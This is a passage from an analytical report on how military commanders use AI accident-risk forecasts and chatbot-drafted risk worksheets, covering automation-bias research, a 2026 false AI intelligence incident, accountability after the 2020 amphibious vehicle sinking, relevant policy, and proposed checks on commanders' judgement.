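The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 people, including adults in the United States, Japan and France and city dwellers in China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn, who published the survey in 2024, found that people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it better. Very few knew that much, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. People in the larger survey were also more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice than on a human's, especially if the AI had been extensively tested.

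This could mean that giving everyone in a force a short introduction to AI would increase their trust in it faster than their judgement. But the West Point comparison found no such link, and the two studies share their civilian participants, so they aren't independent evidence.

The available research on experienced officers measures their opinions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. The officers judged descriptions of AI systems for strategic decisions, and the researcher varied the systems' features to see which ones affected the officers' trust. Their trust depended on a combination of technical features, how the military would use the system, and oversight.

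Lushenko's experiment on battlefield AI varied nine features of the technology, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. Lushenko (2024) reports that service members generally doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major power, and that their trust depended on the machine's specifications, its apparent effectiveness and how it was regulated.

Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using a tool. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they don't trust. Similarly, a squadron commander who thinks a unit forecast's high risk rating is nonsense may still cancel an exercise, because the wing commander can see the rating too and would ask about it after an accident. A survey of trust would classify this commander as a sceptic, even though the commander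 followed the rating.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They list sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers as groups still to test. A colonel has seen more accidents than a cadet and may notice when a rating makes no sense, but may also be quicker to dismiss a rating that contradicts 25 years of habit.

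### The mistake a low rating invites

The West Point experiment couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who got no advice had no second chance to answer. Unit forecasts create many opportunities for these errors, because more than half of the Air Force's ratings are low, and companies at Fort Carson with few recent incidents get no email.

It is also hard for a commander to tell when a low rating is wrong. Serious accidents are so rare that a model that rated every squadron low would seem right to almost every commander, and people stop checking a model that always seems right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

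The wording of a rating can make commanders more likely to misread it. The Naval Safety Command uses both "baseline risk" and "low risk" for a green dot. "Baseline" suggests the ordinary danger of going to sea, while "low" suggests less than that. Under either label, a green dot for collisions and groundings does not measure the risk of this afternoon's live-fire exercise.

Commanders may also feel that they risk less by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. A commander who cancels a good exercise because of a false alarm has to explain the decision that week, while one who skips a visit to the night shift because the risk rating is low will probably never have to explain it.

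The potential harm from omission depends on how many accidents the tool misses. Suppose extra attention prevents one in ten accidents or incidents in flagged units, but leaders of unflagged units become less careful. The table uses the earlier estimates to show how much the risk in unflagged units would have to rise to cancel the benefit.

| | Events a year after a flag | Events a year without a flag | Rise that cancels the benefit |
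|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force on-duty Class A mishaps | 28 | 6 | 47% |
| Fort Carson email alerts | 38 | 115 to 173 | 2% to 3% |

If the Air Force's published recall is accurate, few serious accidents happen in squadrons without a high rating, so the Air Force could tolerate a good deal of relaxation in those squadrons. At Fort Carson, most incidents probably happen in weeks without an alert, so a slight drop in attention during those weeks would wipe out the gain from the alerts. A captain there should infer almost nothing from not receiving an alert email.

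Researchers could test for omission fairly easily by giving officers a plan for a training exercise with one serious hidden hazard, such as a river that will be too deep to cross by the time the trucks arrive. One group would see a low risk rating for the unit, another a high rating, and a third no rating. If the officers who saw a low rating found the hazard less often than those who saw none, the rating would have made them less careful.

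### When a second opinion is independent

The Naval Safety Command advises leaders that if its model agrees with what they are already tracking, the agreement is "an independent verification" of their judgement. The agreement is independent only if the model and the leader used different evidence.

In an invented example, a commodore oversees a group of destroyers, and 10 percent of such ships have a serious weakness, such as a poorly trained bridge team. The commodore worries about 60 percent of the weak ships and 15 percent of the sound ones. The model gives red dots to weak and sound ships at the same rates, and green dots to the rest.

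| Commodore | Model | Chance that the ship has a serious weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | Not consulted | 31% |
| Worried | Red, based on different evidence | 64% |
| Worried | Red, based on the same evidence | 31% |
| Worried | Green, based on different evidence | 17% |
| Not worried | Red, based on different evidence | 17% |

The commodore is four times as likely to worry about a weak ship as about a sound one. When the commodore worries, the odds that the ship is weak therefore rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. A red dot based on different evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:9, or 64 percent. If the dot only repeats the commodore's own reasons, the probability stays at 31 percent.

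Suppose the commodore is worried about a ship because its bridge team was slow to notice a fishing boat during a visit. The model's data probably don't include that incident. If the model gives the ship a red dot because its crew is inexperienced, the commodore has two separate reasons for concern.

Now suppose the commodore is worried because a third of the crew is new and the ship's schedule has just changed. The model takes both into account. Its red dot gives the commodore's rule of thumb some support, because it shows that similar conditions preceded accidents on other ships. But it provides no new facts about this ship, so the commodore shouldn't feel twice as sure.

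Agreement between a commander and a model can be circular. If a commodore started worrying after seeing the model's results in last month's Navy briefing, this month's results will often match that worry. Crew turnover is measured over 12 months and experience changes slowly, so the new results largely repeat the old ones.

To tell these situations apart, the commodore can write down the reasons for concern before opening the briefing, then compare them with its list of risk drivers. Any reason that isn't on the list is probably separate evidence.

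The Navy recommends a closer look when a red dot marks a ship that leaders weren't watching, but it has no advice for a leader who is worried about a ship with a green dot. In the example, the chance of a serious weakness is 17 percent in both cases, compared with the usual 10 percent, so leaders have as much reason to investigate the second ship as the first. If the worry is about something the model has no data on, such as a faulty radar, the green dot is no reason to worry less.

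CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists confirmation bias as one of the problems that can affect commanders who use decision-support systems. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's existing view. A commander who treats every agreement with the model as verification and explains away every disagreement will grow more confident each time, whether or not the model is accurate.

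### Two cases from operations

Military history has examples of both rejecting right advice and following wrong advice. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

The more recent case involves a chatbot. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly claimed that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the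 intelligence report "almost started a war".

According to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo from information that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had given it. Aircraft were already flying when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that the analyst had used AI again to put the finding in the standard format of an official intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting.

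The officers who received the report may not have known they were following a machine's advice. In the West Point experiment, every participant knew who the adviser was and how much it had been tested. Without that information, an officer has no reason to be more careful than usual.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. This is only their impression, and older officials nearly acted on the false AI report. It also doesn't contradict the West Point result, which compared cadets with civilians of their own age, not with older officers.

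### What carries over to training

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another. The Chinese ship case applies most directly to risk worksheets. A chatbot's draft on a DD Form 2977 looks the same as one a sergeant wrote after walking the route, and the officer who signs it may not know which it is. A bad worksheet usually has smaller consequences than a clash with China, but the officials in the ship case had a strong reason to look again before boarding, and an officer approving a routine road march has much less reason to check.

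The situation aboard the *Vincennes* was closer to that of an instructor who gets a heat alarm during a march than to that of a commander planning an exercise. A commander who doubts a monthly forecast has days to telephone or visit the squadron. The instructor has only a few minutes to respond, and most alarms are false. After several false alarms, an instructor could easily dismiss the next alarm because the soldier seems fine.

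Unlike a unit forecast, each of the adviser's answers in the aircraft task was either right or wrong, and participants could check it against a picture. A high risk rating isn't wrong just because the month passes without an accident, any more than a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain is wrong because the day stays dry. A commander makes a mistake by giving the rating more or less weight than its accuracy justifies, for example by cancelling a flight solely because the squadron is rated high, or by ignoring the ratings after a year of high ratings and no accidents.

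## Who answers for a risk accepted on a machine's advice, and what checks are proposed?

The commander who accepts a risk answers for it, wherever the advice came from. Software has no rank, so it can't be a risk acceptance authority, and the US worksheet ends with a named officer's decision. In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* (2026), Army officers Shackelford and Lilly write that commanders who use AI are still responsible for assessing risk and making the final decision. They also want leaders to be free to depart from any solution a computer ranks as optimal.

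No service seems to have publicly disciplined a commander over an accident forecast or a worksheet filled out by a chatbot. A fatal training accident in 2020, which involved no AI, shows how far a commander's responsibility can extend.

### The sinking off San Clemente Island

On 30 July 2020, thirteen US Marine assault amphibious vehicles, which are armoured troop carriers that can travel on water, left the USS *Somerset* for a practice raid on San Clemente Island, off California. One broke down on the island, delaying the return by about five hours. Nine vehicles then set out for the ship. One leaked in several places, its transmission failed, and its pumps couldn't keep up with the water. It sank with 16 people aboard, killing eight Marines and a sailor.

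The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps releases command investigation into the assault amphibious vehicle mishap* (2021) attributes the accident to bad maintenance, a crew that didn't get its passengers out in time, and poor passenger training in vehicle safety. The day before the raid, the commanders had approved a briefing that included a risk assessment. According to the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances*, the assessment left out some hazards of taking the vehicles to sea, including the possibility of one sinking. The investigating admiral didn't think this caused the accident, but wrote that planners who had considered a sinking might have prepared better controls.

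The safety boats were a control that failed. The plan called for two in each direction. On the way out, the ship's boat was broken, so two of the amphibious vehicles served as safety boats instead. For the return, the ship's captain assumed the Marines would do this again, while the Marine platoon commander assumed the ship would send a boat, so neither provided safety boats.

It was just as unclear who could stop the launch from the beach. The captain thought the Marine raid commander had that authority. The platoon thought it needed the ship's permission, which a watch supervisor gave by radio without the captain's knowledge. The captain learned of the launch only after the officer on the bridge saw the vehicles in the water.

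The services removed several officers from command, and in June 2022 the Secretary of the Navy censured five. The table is based on Marine Corps Times' *5 officers censured for 2020 amphibious vehicle sinking* (2022) and the Marine Corps statement.

| Officer's post | Main failing cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Landing battalion commander | Relied on others' word that the Marines could swim and the vehicle's faults were fixed | Lost command, October 2020 |
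| Commander of the Marine expeditionary unit | "Knew or should have known" that water training was incomplete and the vehicles were in poor condition | Lost command, March 2021; censure |
| Vehicle battalion commander | Incomplete training and poor vehicles | Lost command; censure |
| Navy task force commander | Approved a briefing that missed hazards and left authority unclear | Censure |
| Captain of the *Somerset* | Did not control the vehicles in the water or check on safety boats | Censure |
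| Commanding general of the parent force | Did not recognise the risks or ensure that the vehicles were fit for use | Censure, after retiring |

*Navy Investigation into Deadly AAV Mishap Finds Issues But No Direct Link* (2021) reports that the general who had commanded the division also lost a later post as the Marine Corps' inspector general. Every Marine in the chain of command from that general down received some discipline, according to Marine Corps Times, but the Navy removed no sailor from a leadership post. A censure carries no legal penalty, but CBS News' *Navy censures five in deadly sinking of amphibious vehicle* notes that it often ends an officer's career.

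The landing battalion's commander was held responsible despite being misinformed. At least two of the Marines aboard had no swimming qualification, although others had reported that they did. The commander would probably still have been held responsible if an app had marked them as qualified, because the commander could have had someone check the records before the raid.

Officers also answered for failures that investigators didn't consider causes. The captain's letter concedes the investigation did not find that the ship caused the sinking. Coffee or Die reports that the Secretary held the five accountable because of their positions, not because he thought they were directly responsible.

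Another dashboard probably would not have helped. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Forming of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit* (2021) lists the readiness reports, quarterly summits and weekly meetings that the generals used to look for risks. The commanding general also consulted an outside analyst and a red team, whose job is to challenge plans. The subordinate generals still worried about "blind spots". A forecast might have flagged the unit's poor preparation, but someone would still have had to put a safety boat in the water.

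### Should the commander answer alone?

The missing safety boat is a good argument for making one person answer for the whole event, because two capable officers each left the boats to the other. After the accident, the Navy ruled that only the ship's captain or a designated control officer may let the vehicles enter the water, and only after a standard briefing. When software assesses risk, everyone can also leave problems to the software. A commander who could blame a low risk rating for an accident would have less reason to visit the night shift.

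However, punishing a commander doesn't fix a flawed model. If the Air Force's forecast underestimates the risk for squadrons that have just received a new aircraft, only the Safety Center can correct it, and until it does, the next commander will get the same misleading rating.

This is the main reason to share responsibility with developers and the institution. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British discussion aid for teams that develop military AI, presents a hypothetical case in which a commander orders a strike because an AI system used flawed data about where civilians were. It makes the developers responsible for the system's accuracy, and the armed force responsible for training its users and setting rules for them. Commanders stay "ultimately accountable". The case study isn't official policy, and it concerns a far graver decision than approving a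 road march. But the same division of responsibility makes sense for a forecast that rates 2,400 squadrons, since one fault can mislead hundreds of commanders at once.

Armed forces already apply something like this to equipment. In the 2020 case, a lieutenant general answered for the condition of vehicles that a platoon took to sea. But when responsibility is shared, each party can blame the others, and a contractor who builds a model is largely beyond military discipline. The phrase "ultimately accountable" also leaves unclear who should have noticed which fault.

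Some critics fear that commanders will take the blame for a machine they weren't allowed to examine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* on military AI, raise a related worry about whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". Air Force commanders are in a mild version of this position, because they can see the rating and its main drivers but can't check the calculations or the Safety Center's tests.

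The reply is that a commander can examine the training without examining the model, for example by checking whether a driver has slept or a Marine can swim. This is persuasive for accident forecasts, because a rating doesn't authorise any event. It is weaker for a heat alarm, because an instructor has minutes to decide and can't see what the sensor measured. It is weaker still if superiors order a unit to follow a tool's advice.

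The fairest arrangement is to hold people responsible for what they could have checked or changed. The table applies this to some invented failures.

| What went wrong | Who should answer, and for what |
|---|---|
| Tests showed that the model misses accidents involving a new aircraft, but the dashboard didn't mention it | The model's owner, for not disclosing a known weakness |
| A commander skipped a required inspection because the rating was low | The commander, for skipping the inspection |
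| A commander asked for more mechanics after a high rating, and the wing refused without offering to reduce the flying | The officer who refused, for leaving the squadron with the shortage |
| A chatbot's worksheet left out a river crossing that was in the plan | The leader who submitted it and the officer who approved it, for not comparing it with the plan |
| Everyone took sensible steps, and an accident followed anyway | Possibly nobody |

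Armed forces may find the last row the hardest to accept. An officer can accept a medium risk for good reasons and still lose a soldier. If every death leads to censure, commanders will learn to avoid hard training rather than to judge risk well.

### Could a red rating be used against a commander?

A red rating could probably be used against a commander who accepted the risk, at least in the United States. One of the censure letters applied the standard "knew or should have known", and a red rating is a dated record that the unit had been warned. The Air Force Safety Center says its dashboard displays each squadron's past risk as well as its current rating, so an investigator could look back at what the commander might have seen.

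Blaming a commander who accepted a high risk rating would often be unfair, because hindsight makes the rating look like an ignored warning. By the Air Force's own figures, an investigator looking back from a Class A mishap will find a high rating about four times in five. But the commander has to decide before any accident, and only about 1 high rating in 258 comes before such an accident on duty.

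A high rating by itself is therefore poor evidence of negligence. It is stronger evidence if the dashboard listed a shortage of supervisors, the commander did nothing about it, and an unsupervised crew then had the accident. An investigator should ask what the commander did about the listed risk factors they could control, and whether the same response would have seemed reasonable in a month without an accident.

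American rules on privileged safety information offer some protection, but probably not for the rating itself. After a serious accident, a safety board looks for causes to help the services prevent another. The Department of Defense protects the board's analysis and anything a witness tells investigators under a promise of confidentiality. Nobody may use this information to support discipline or present it to an evaluation board. In the Air Force, breaking the mandatory rules on this information is an offence under military law, according to a Department of the Air Force safety instruction (2023).

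The privilege is meant to encourage candour. Segura's *How Privileged Safety Information Safeguards Mission Readiness* presents the Air Force Safety Center's view that without it, witnesses would weigh their own risk before speaking. The command investigations of the 2020 sinking illustrate the problem. Findings from such investigations can lead to discipline, and investigators formally advised several witnesses of their rights. In the inquiry into how the unit was formed, two of the 47 people approached declined to give statements.

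The privilege has limits. A promise of confidentiality must be explicit, and it protects only what the witness tells the safety investigator. It does not protect the same facts if they come from another source. The Air Force can also run a separate accident investigation and use its findings for any authorised purpose. Its investigators could ask the commander about the rating or look at the dashboard.

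The privilege section of the Pentagon's 2011 instruction, as amended in 2019, doesn't mention forecasts. A rating calculated from accident dates and staffing records doesn't reveal what a witness told investigators or what the board thought. The Safety Center lets any user of the Air Force's analytics system view the dashboard, although some elements require access to privileged information. This suggests the Center doesn't treat the ratings as privileged. If a later version of the model is trained on investigators' findings on causes, lawyers could argue that its ratings reveal protected material.

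The services should decide how ratings may be used in disciplinary cases before an accident forces them to. Making ratings privileged would stop a board from using them to punish a commander, but it might also prevent a commander from proving that they had cited a red rating when asking for more mechanics. A narrower rule would work better, and could forbid discipline based on a rating's colour alone while letting both sides cite the facts behind it, such as the number of vacant posts.

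### Which rules cover a safety dashboard?

Directive 3000.09, the best-known US policy on military autonomy, governs weapon systems and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*). People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*), but a forecast of vehicle accidents is clearly not one. The directive may also change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*).

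The Department of Defense's AI ethical principles apply because they also cover non-combat uses. The department's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* turns the principles into questions and a scoring method, and the decision maker sets the acceptable level of risk. If a tool exceeds that level, a higher authority should decide whether to field it. But the guide is voluntary, and its scores don't determine whether a tool passes. Its scale is also too coarse for accidents, since the lowest probability band runs from 0 to about 20 percent. A 1-in-258 chance of a serious accident and a 1-in-5 chance of an incident after a Fort Carson alert would both count as "very unlikely".

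The status of such guidance became less certain on 9 January 2026, five days before the Air Force announced its forecasting tool. In a memo on becoming an "AI-first" force, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. The memo says moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

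Defense One (2026) counts "responsible AI" among the blockers. The memo's list of blockers doesn't include the term, but a separate section redefines it, mainly as avoiding ideologically biased models and contract terms that limit lawful military use. The memo makes voluntary checks easier to drop, but it doesn't cancel the ethical principles or change who accepts risk in training.

Its supporters reasonably argue that user feedback finds faults faster than a long certification process. That may well be true for a chatbot's worksheets, since an instructor can spot a missing hazard the same day. But fatal accidents are too rare for users to find faults quickly in forecasts of them.

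The memo also requires the AI office to judge tools partly by how much people use them, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect on the mission. A safety dashboard that commanders open every month could score well on use even if it prevents no accidents.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the closest international text on this question. It says governments should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration covers forecasts because it counts decision-support systems as military AI, but it isn't legally binding. NATO's 2021 principles also call for clear human responsibility and for AI whose workings people can understand and trace.

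Britain has a more detailed policy, JSP 936, on how its armed forces should develop and use dependable AI. The British case study directs development teams to a risk toolkit in the policy's second part and says its own advice can't replace an ethical risk assessment. Australia reviews new weapons under Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which is covered in Assaad and colleagues' collection. Those reviews probably wouldn't cover a dashboard for training accidents. So in all these countries, somebody must decide locally what a commander may do with a risk rating.

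### Checks on the commander's judgement

One proposal is for commanders to **judge the unit before seeing its score**. They would write down which activities worry them most, then open the dashboard. The proposal applies Siddique's argument about AI drafts to forecasts. The evidence is indirect. Participants in the West Point experiment always answered before getting advice, so the experiment can't show whether that order helps.

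The check takes each squadron only five minutes a month, or one hour a year, which adds up to 2,400 hours a year across the Air Force's 2,400 squadrons. It becomes less useful over time, though, because commanders will remember last month's rating and most of the drivers change slowly.

Another proposal is to **record commanders' reasons for departing from the risk score**. CSET's 2025 report on AI for military decisions recommends something similar. Each unit would have a responsible-AI officer, much like a safety officer, who records the system's flaws and users' mistakes and reports incidents to a higher authority. A log of departures would add cases in which a commander overruled the tool and turned out to be right, and developers could learn from these. If ten commanders write that the model doesn't account for an aircraft being worn out, the model probably needs maintenance data.

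A rule that makes commanders write a paragraph to disagree with a rating but only click to agree could make automation bias worse, because busy people will agree. It would be better to ask for one sentence either way, or to ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases. Logging the reasons also creates a legal problem. A disciplinary board could probably read a note explaining why a commander did little about a red rating, because such notes lack the confidentiality of testimony to a safety investigator. Commanders who know this will write with the board in mind, so the services will get few honest notes unless they limit how anyone can use them.

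**Training people on the tool's errors** has the widest official support. CSET recommends that operators learn what a system can and can't do, with formal exams for those involved in lethal operations, and the Political Declaration recommends similar training. It is less clear whether such training works. At West Point, knowing more about AI didn't predict who would resist wrong advice.

A general lecture on AI is therefore unlikely to do much. A better lesson would show commanders the risk ratings of several real squadrons and the factors behind them, ask what they would do, and then reveal which squadrons had accidents. They would see that some squadrons rated red went months without an accident, while some rated medium had a crash. An instructor could include a low rating for a unit with an obvious danger in its training plan, to see which commanders stop looking for hazards. Giving every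 squadron commander a two-hour lesson would take about 4,800 hours of their time in total. The Air Force could test it on half of them first.

### Checks on the tool and its use

**Local testing before use** means checking a tool on the kind of unit that will rely on it. CSET proposes regularly certifying units that use decision-support systems and sending performance data to analysts who keep testing the systems. A former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency argues in The Cipher Brief that the government should accredit models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe in general. Both proposals make sense for risk tools, because results measured across the whole force may not hold for one type of unit.

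A single wing has too few serious accidents to do this testing. With 20 squadrons, it would have an on-duty Class A mishap about once every three and a half years, so a ten-year test might include three. The Safety Center has to do that testing instead. If the Air Force has 5,000 Class E mishaps a year, the invented figure used earlier, the wing would have about 42 a year, enough for a rough check on minor accidents within a few years. A wing can also check its own data in an afternoon, for example whether the dashboard has the right commander and the right number of mechanics.

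Chatbots are easier to test but change more often. The January memo calls for deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release, so a test done in spring may not apply to the model soldiers use in summer. Instructors could keep 20 invented exercises with known hazards and run them through every new version. If a new model misses hazards the old one caught, units should know before they use it for worksheets.

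**Stated limits of use** may bring the most benefit for the effort of these checks. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which people may use a system. For a monthly forecast, they could do this in half a page, stating that a high rating is a reason to inspect a squadron or offer it help, that a low rating never replaces a required check, and that neither can approve or cancel an event. They should also list what the model has no data on, such as maintenance, and the changes that make its ratings unreliable, such as a new aircraft.

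The Safety Center has started on this by calling its tool a proof of concept and not a mishap predictor, but that description doesn't tell commanders what they mustn't do with it. CSET's published summary offers no evidence that written limits change behaviour, and people ignore many rules. Even so, limits give investigators a fair standard to judge commanders by. A commander who used a low risk rating to justify skipping an inspection would have broken a clear rule, while one who kept training under a high rating would not.

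Some might want **a more senior officer to accept the risk when a unit's rating is high**, as already happens when a worksheet shows a high residual risk. A worksheet covers a particular activity, which the officer can approve, reject or send back for another control, but it isn't clear what the officer would be accepting with a forecast for a whole squadron.

It would also require an officer with 20 squadrons to accept about five high ratings in an average month, and the signing would soon become routine. A short conversation about what the commander needs, held when a squadron is first rated red, would be a better use of the senior officer's time. Approval at a higher level should still depend on the activity. A night river crossing with a high residual risk needs a senior signature even if the unit is rated green.

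The last proposal is to **keep scores out of performance reports**. Forecasts that count past incidents already give units a reason to under-report, and they would have a stronger one if a red rating could prevent a commander's promotion. There are precedents in the privilege rules, which keep safety findings away from evaluation boards, and in the Department of Defense's rules for aviation hazard programmes, which direct the services to encourage people to report hazards and solve problems "without fear of adverse action".

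Such a rule would be easy to write but difficult to enforce, because the senior officers who see the ratings also influence the commanders' careers and can't forget what they've seen. A service could compare the promotion rates of commanders whose squadrons were often rated red with those of commanders in similar squadrons that weren't. It could also watch for a fall in minor accident reports after the tool arrives, with no matching fall in clinic visits.

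This rule deprives superiors of some useful evidence, because a squadron rated red for two years may have a poor leader. But they can still judge that leader by things they can see directly, such as skipped inspections or untrained crews, which are better evidence than a rating that depends on the season and the number of vacant posts.

### How to tell whether a signature means anything

All of these arrangements rely on a person who thinks before signing. The Pentagon offers a similar assurance about weapons. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, an official says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The same report describes revised targeting doctrine that anticipates AI starting an action while a human monitors it. Sceptics reply that a human in the loop may approve whatever appears on the screen.

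Their concern is reasonable, as a case without AI shows. Senior officers approved the briefing for the 2020 raid even though it didn't consider that a vehicle might sink. A busy commander who trusts the staff can just as easily sign a risk worksheet written by a chatbot.

Counting approvals won't show whether commanders are deferring to the model's ratings. An officer who approves all 200 worksheets in a year may be careless, or may have a staff that sends up only good ones. Several of the proposed checks would show more. One is to have commanders record a judgement before they see the score, so that the service can look at the cases where the two differ. If commanders adopt the model's rating in 95 of 100 such cases, including many where they had information it lacked, then the ratings are determining most of the decisions. If they almost never change their minds, the tool is probably not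 worth their time.

Planting errors would be a more direct test. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could similarly send 50 approving officers a worksheet for an invented plan in which one serious hazard has no control. If only 15 of them notice, most of the others are signing without checking the plan. The headquarters would have to make sure that no unit acts on the false plan. It should also use the results to improve the process rather than to punish individuals, because punishment would lead officers to look for planted errors instead of assessing the hazards.

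The simplest test is to check in person that the safety measures listed on a worksheet are in place. If it lists two safety boats, an inspector can ask before the launch where they are and who is in charge of them. On San Clemente Island, asking this would have exposed the misunderstanding while the vehicles were still on the beach.
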